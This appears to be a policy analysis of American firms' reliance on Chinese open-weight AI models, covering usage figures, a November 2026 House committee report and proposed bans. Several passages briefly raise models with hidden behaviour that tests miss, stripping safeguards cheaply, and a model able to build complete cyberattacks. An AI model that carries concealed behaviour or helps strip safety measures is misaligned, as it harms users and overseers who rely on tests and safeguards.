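Open-weight models handle a substantial minority of commercial work. They account for 20% of usage by tokens but 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Their revenue per token is therefore about a sixth of that of closed models. Vercel, which hosts web applications, reported that open models handled nearly a third of its AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

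Both figures depend on which customers a service has. OpenRouter, which offers many models through one account, is another common source of usage figures. Chinese models handled 72.7% of its open-model traffic in January 2026, led by DeepSeek (31.1%) and Xiaomi (27.2%), whereas Qwen led in downloads. Longpre and colleagues chose not to rely on OpenRouter because its users and model selection are limited and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere.

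Cursor and Cognition both applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to Moonshot's Kimi models and now sell the results as programming agents. Airbnb uses a customised Qwen model to answer guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that another Qwen model, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS gives the same number as a daily total.

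DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each for computing and operation. The total of at least $125,000 is very little for a company of its size. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. The developers' revenue is therefore a poor guide to their influence, because a company can depend on a model without a contract that would reveal it.

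### The House report on Chinese models

These details came out through a congressional investigation. In April 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees wrote to Airbnb and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, about their use of Chinese models. Jones (2026) first reported the letters in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The chairmen later added DoorDash to the investigation. Their report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, concludes that American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models.

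The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, accept that companies have good reasons to choose Chinese models, which are cheap, nearly as capable as the leading models and easy to customise. They also acknowledge that no American open-weight model matches them on both price and performance. They propose to support American alternatives, find out where Chinese models are running, share information about threats, penalise improper distillation and work with allies. Their most contentious proposal is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

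The chairmen mainly compare the models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, which spread among small American phone companies despite a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen believe AI models could be harder to remove, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removal could take years and cost taxpayers billions.

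Derivative models are hard to trace. A Hugging Face page shows a model's parent only if the uploader adds a tag, and Cursor didn't name the base model of Composer 1.5 when it announced the model. A government office could easily buy a product without knowing which model it contains. Requiring suppliers to disclose the base model would address this and be useful whether or not the government banned anything.

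There is also some evidence that replacing a model takes time. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system, though it said it could switch away from most of the others. Six months is inconvenient, but much shorter than the years it took to replace Huawei's equipment.

Dependence on future releases is a better argument than dependence on existing ones. China can't switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded and runs on American servers, and new licence terms don't normally apply to earlier releases. But a company that always upgrades to the next Qwen would have no newer version to move to if Alibaba stopped publishing them. The chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate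 agreements.

The chairmen also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that widespread use can spread Chinese ideology and security weaknesses even if nobody in Beijing intervenes. Running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, as the committees acknowledge, but it doesn't remove flaws in the model itself. Testing can't rule out hidden behaviour in an American model either, though a government has more power to investigate a developer in its own country.

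Cybersecurity is a separate problem, and a purchasing ban would do little about it. The chairmen report that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. They also say that someone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars in compute. Anyone can already download the weights, and criminals don't have to follow federal purchasing rules. The chairmen say a six-month lag is no longer a safe assumption in this field, although five months is not much shorter.

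A ban would also have drawbacks. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test in Hugging Face's autumn report, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average of $3.99 each, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. A contractor that had to switch from GLM-5.3 to Claude would pay more than three times as much for about the same result. Companies that fine-tune would lose more, because they can't download Claude's weights and would have to repeat their training on a different open model. Most of the large open models that American organisations published in early 2026 derive from Chinese ones, so a ban covering all derivatives would exclude many American releases.

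The case for a ban is therefore strongest for sensitive infrastructure, where a hidden flaw could do the most damage and a higher price matters least. It is much weaker for ordinary federal contractors, who may use a model to summarise documents or write routine code. The committees call the three companies illustrative, so we can't tell from them how many American businesses would struggle to switch.

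In September, Congress advanced a milder measure, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Mozilla notes that Washington had also debated a ban over the summer but decided against it.

Better American models would make any restriction easier to bear, and several appeared in autumn 2026. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has been downloaded 2.44 million times and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B 1.25 million times. Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini received 6,921 likes in 13 days, the fastest start for any Western model on Hugging Face. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, received more than 13,000 in its first month.
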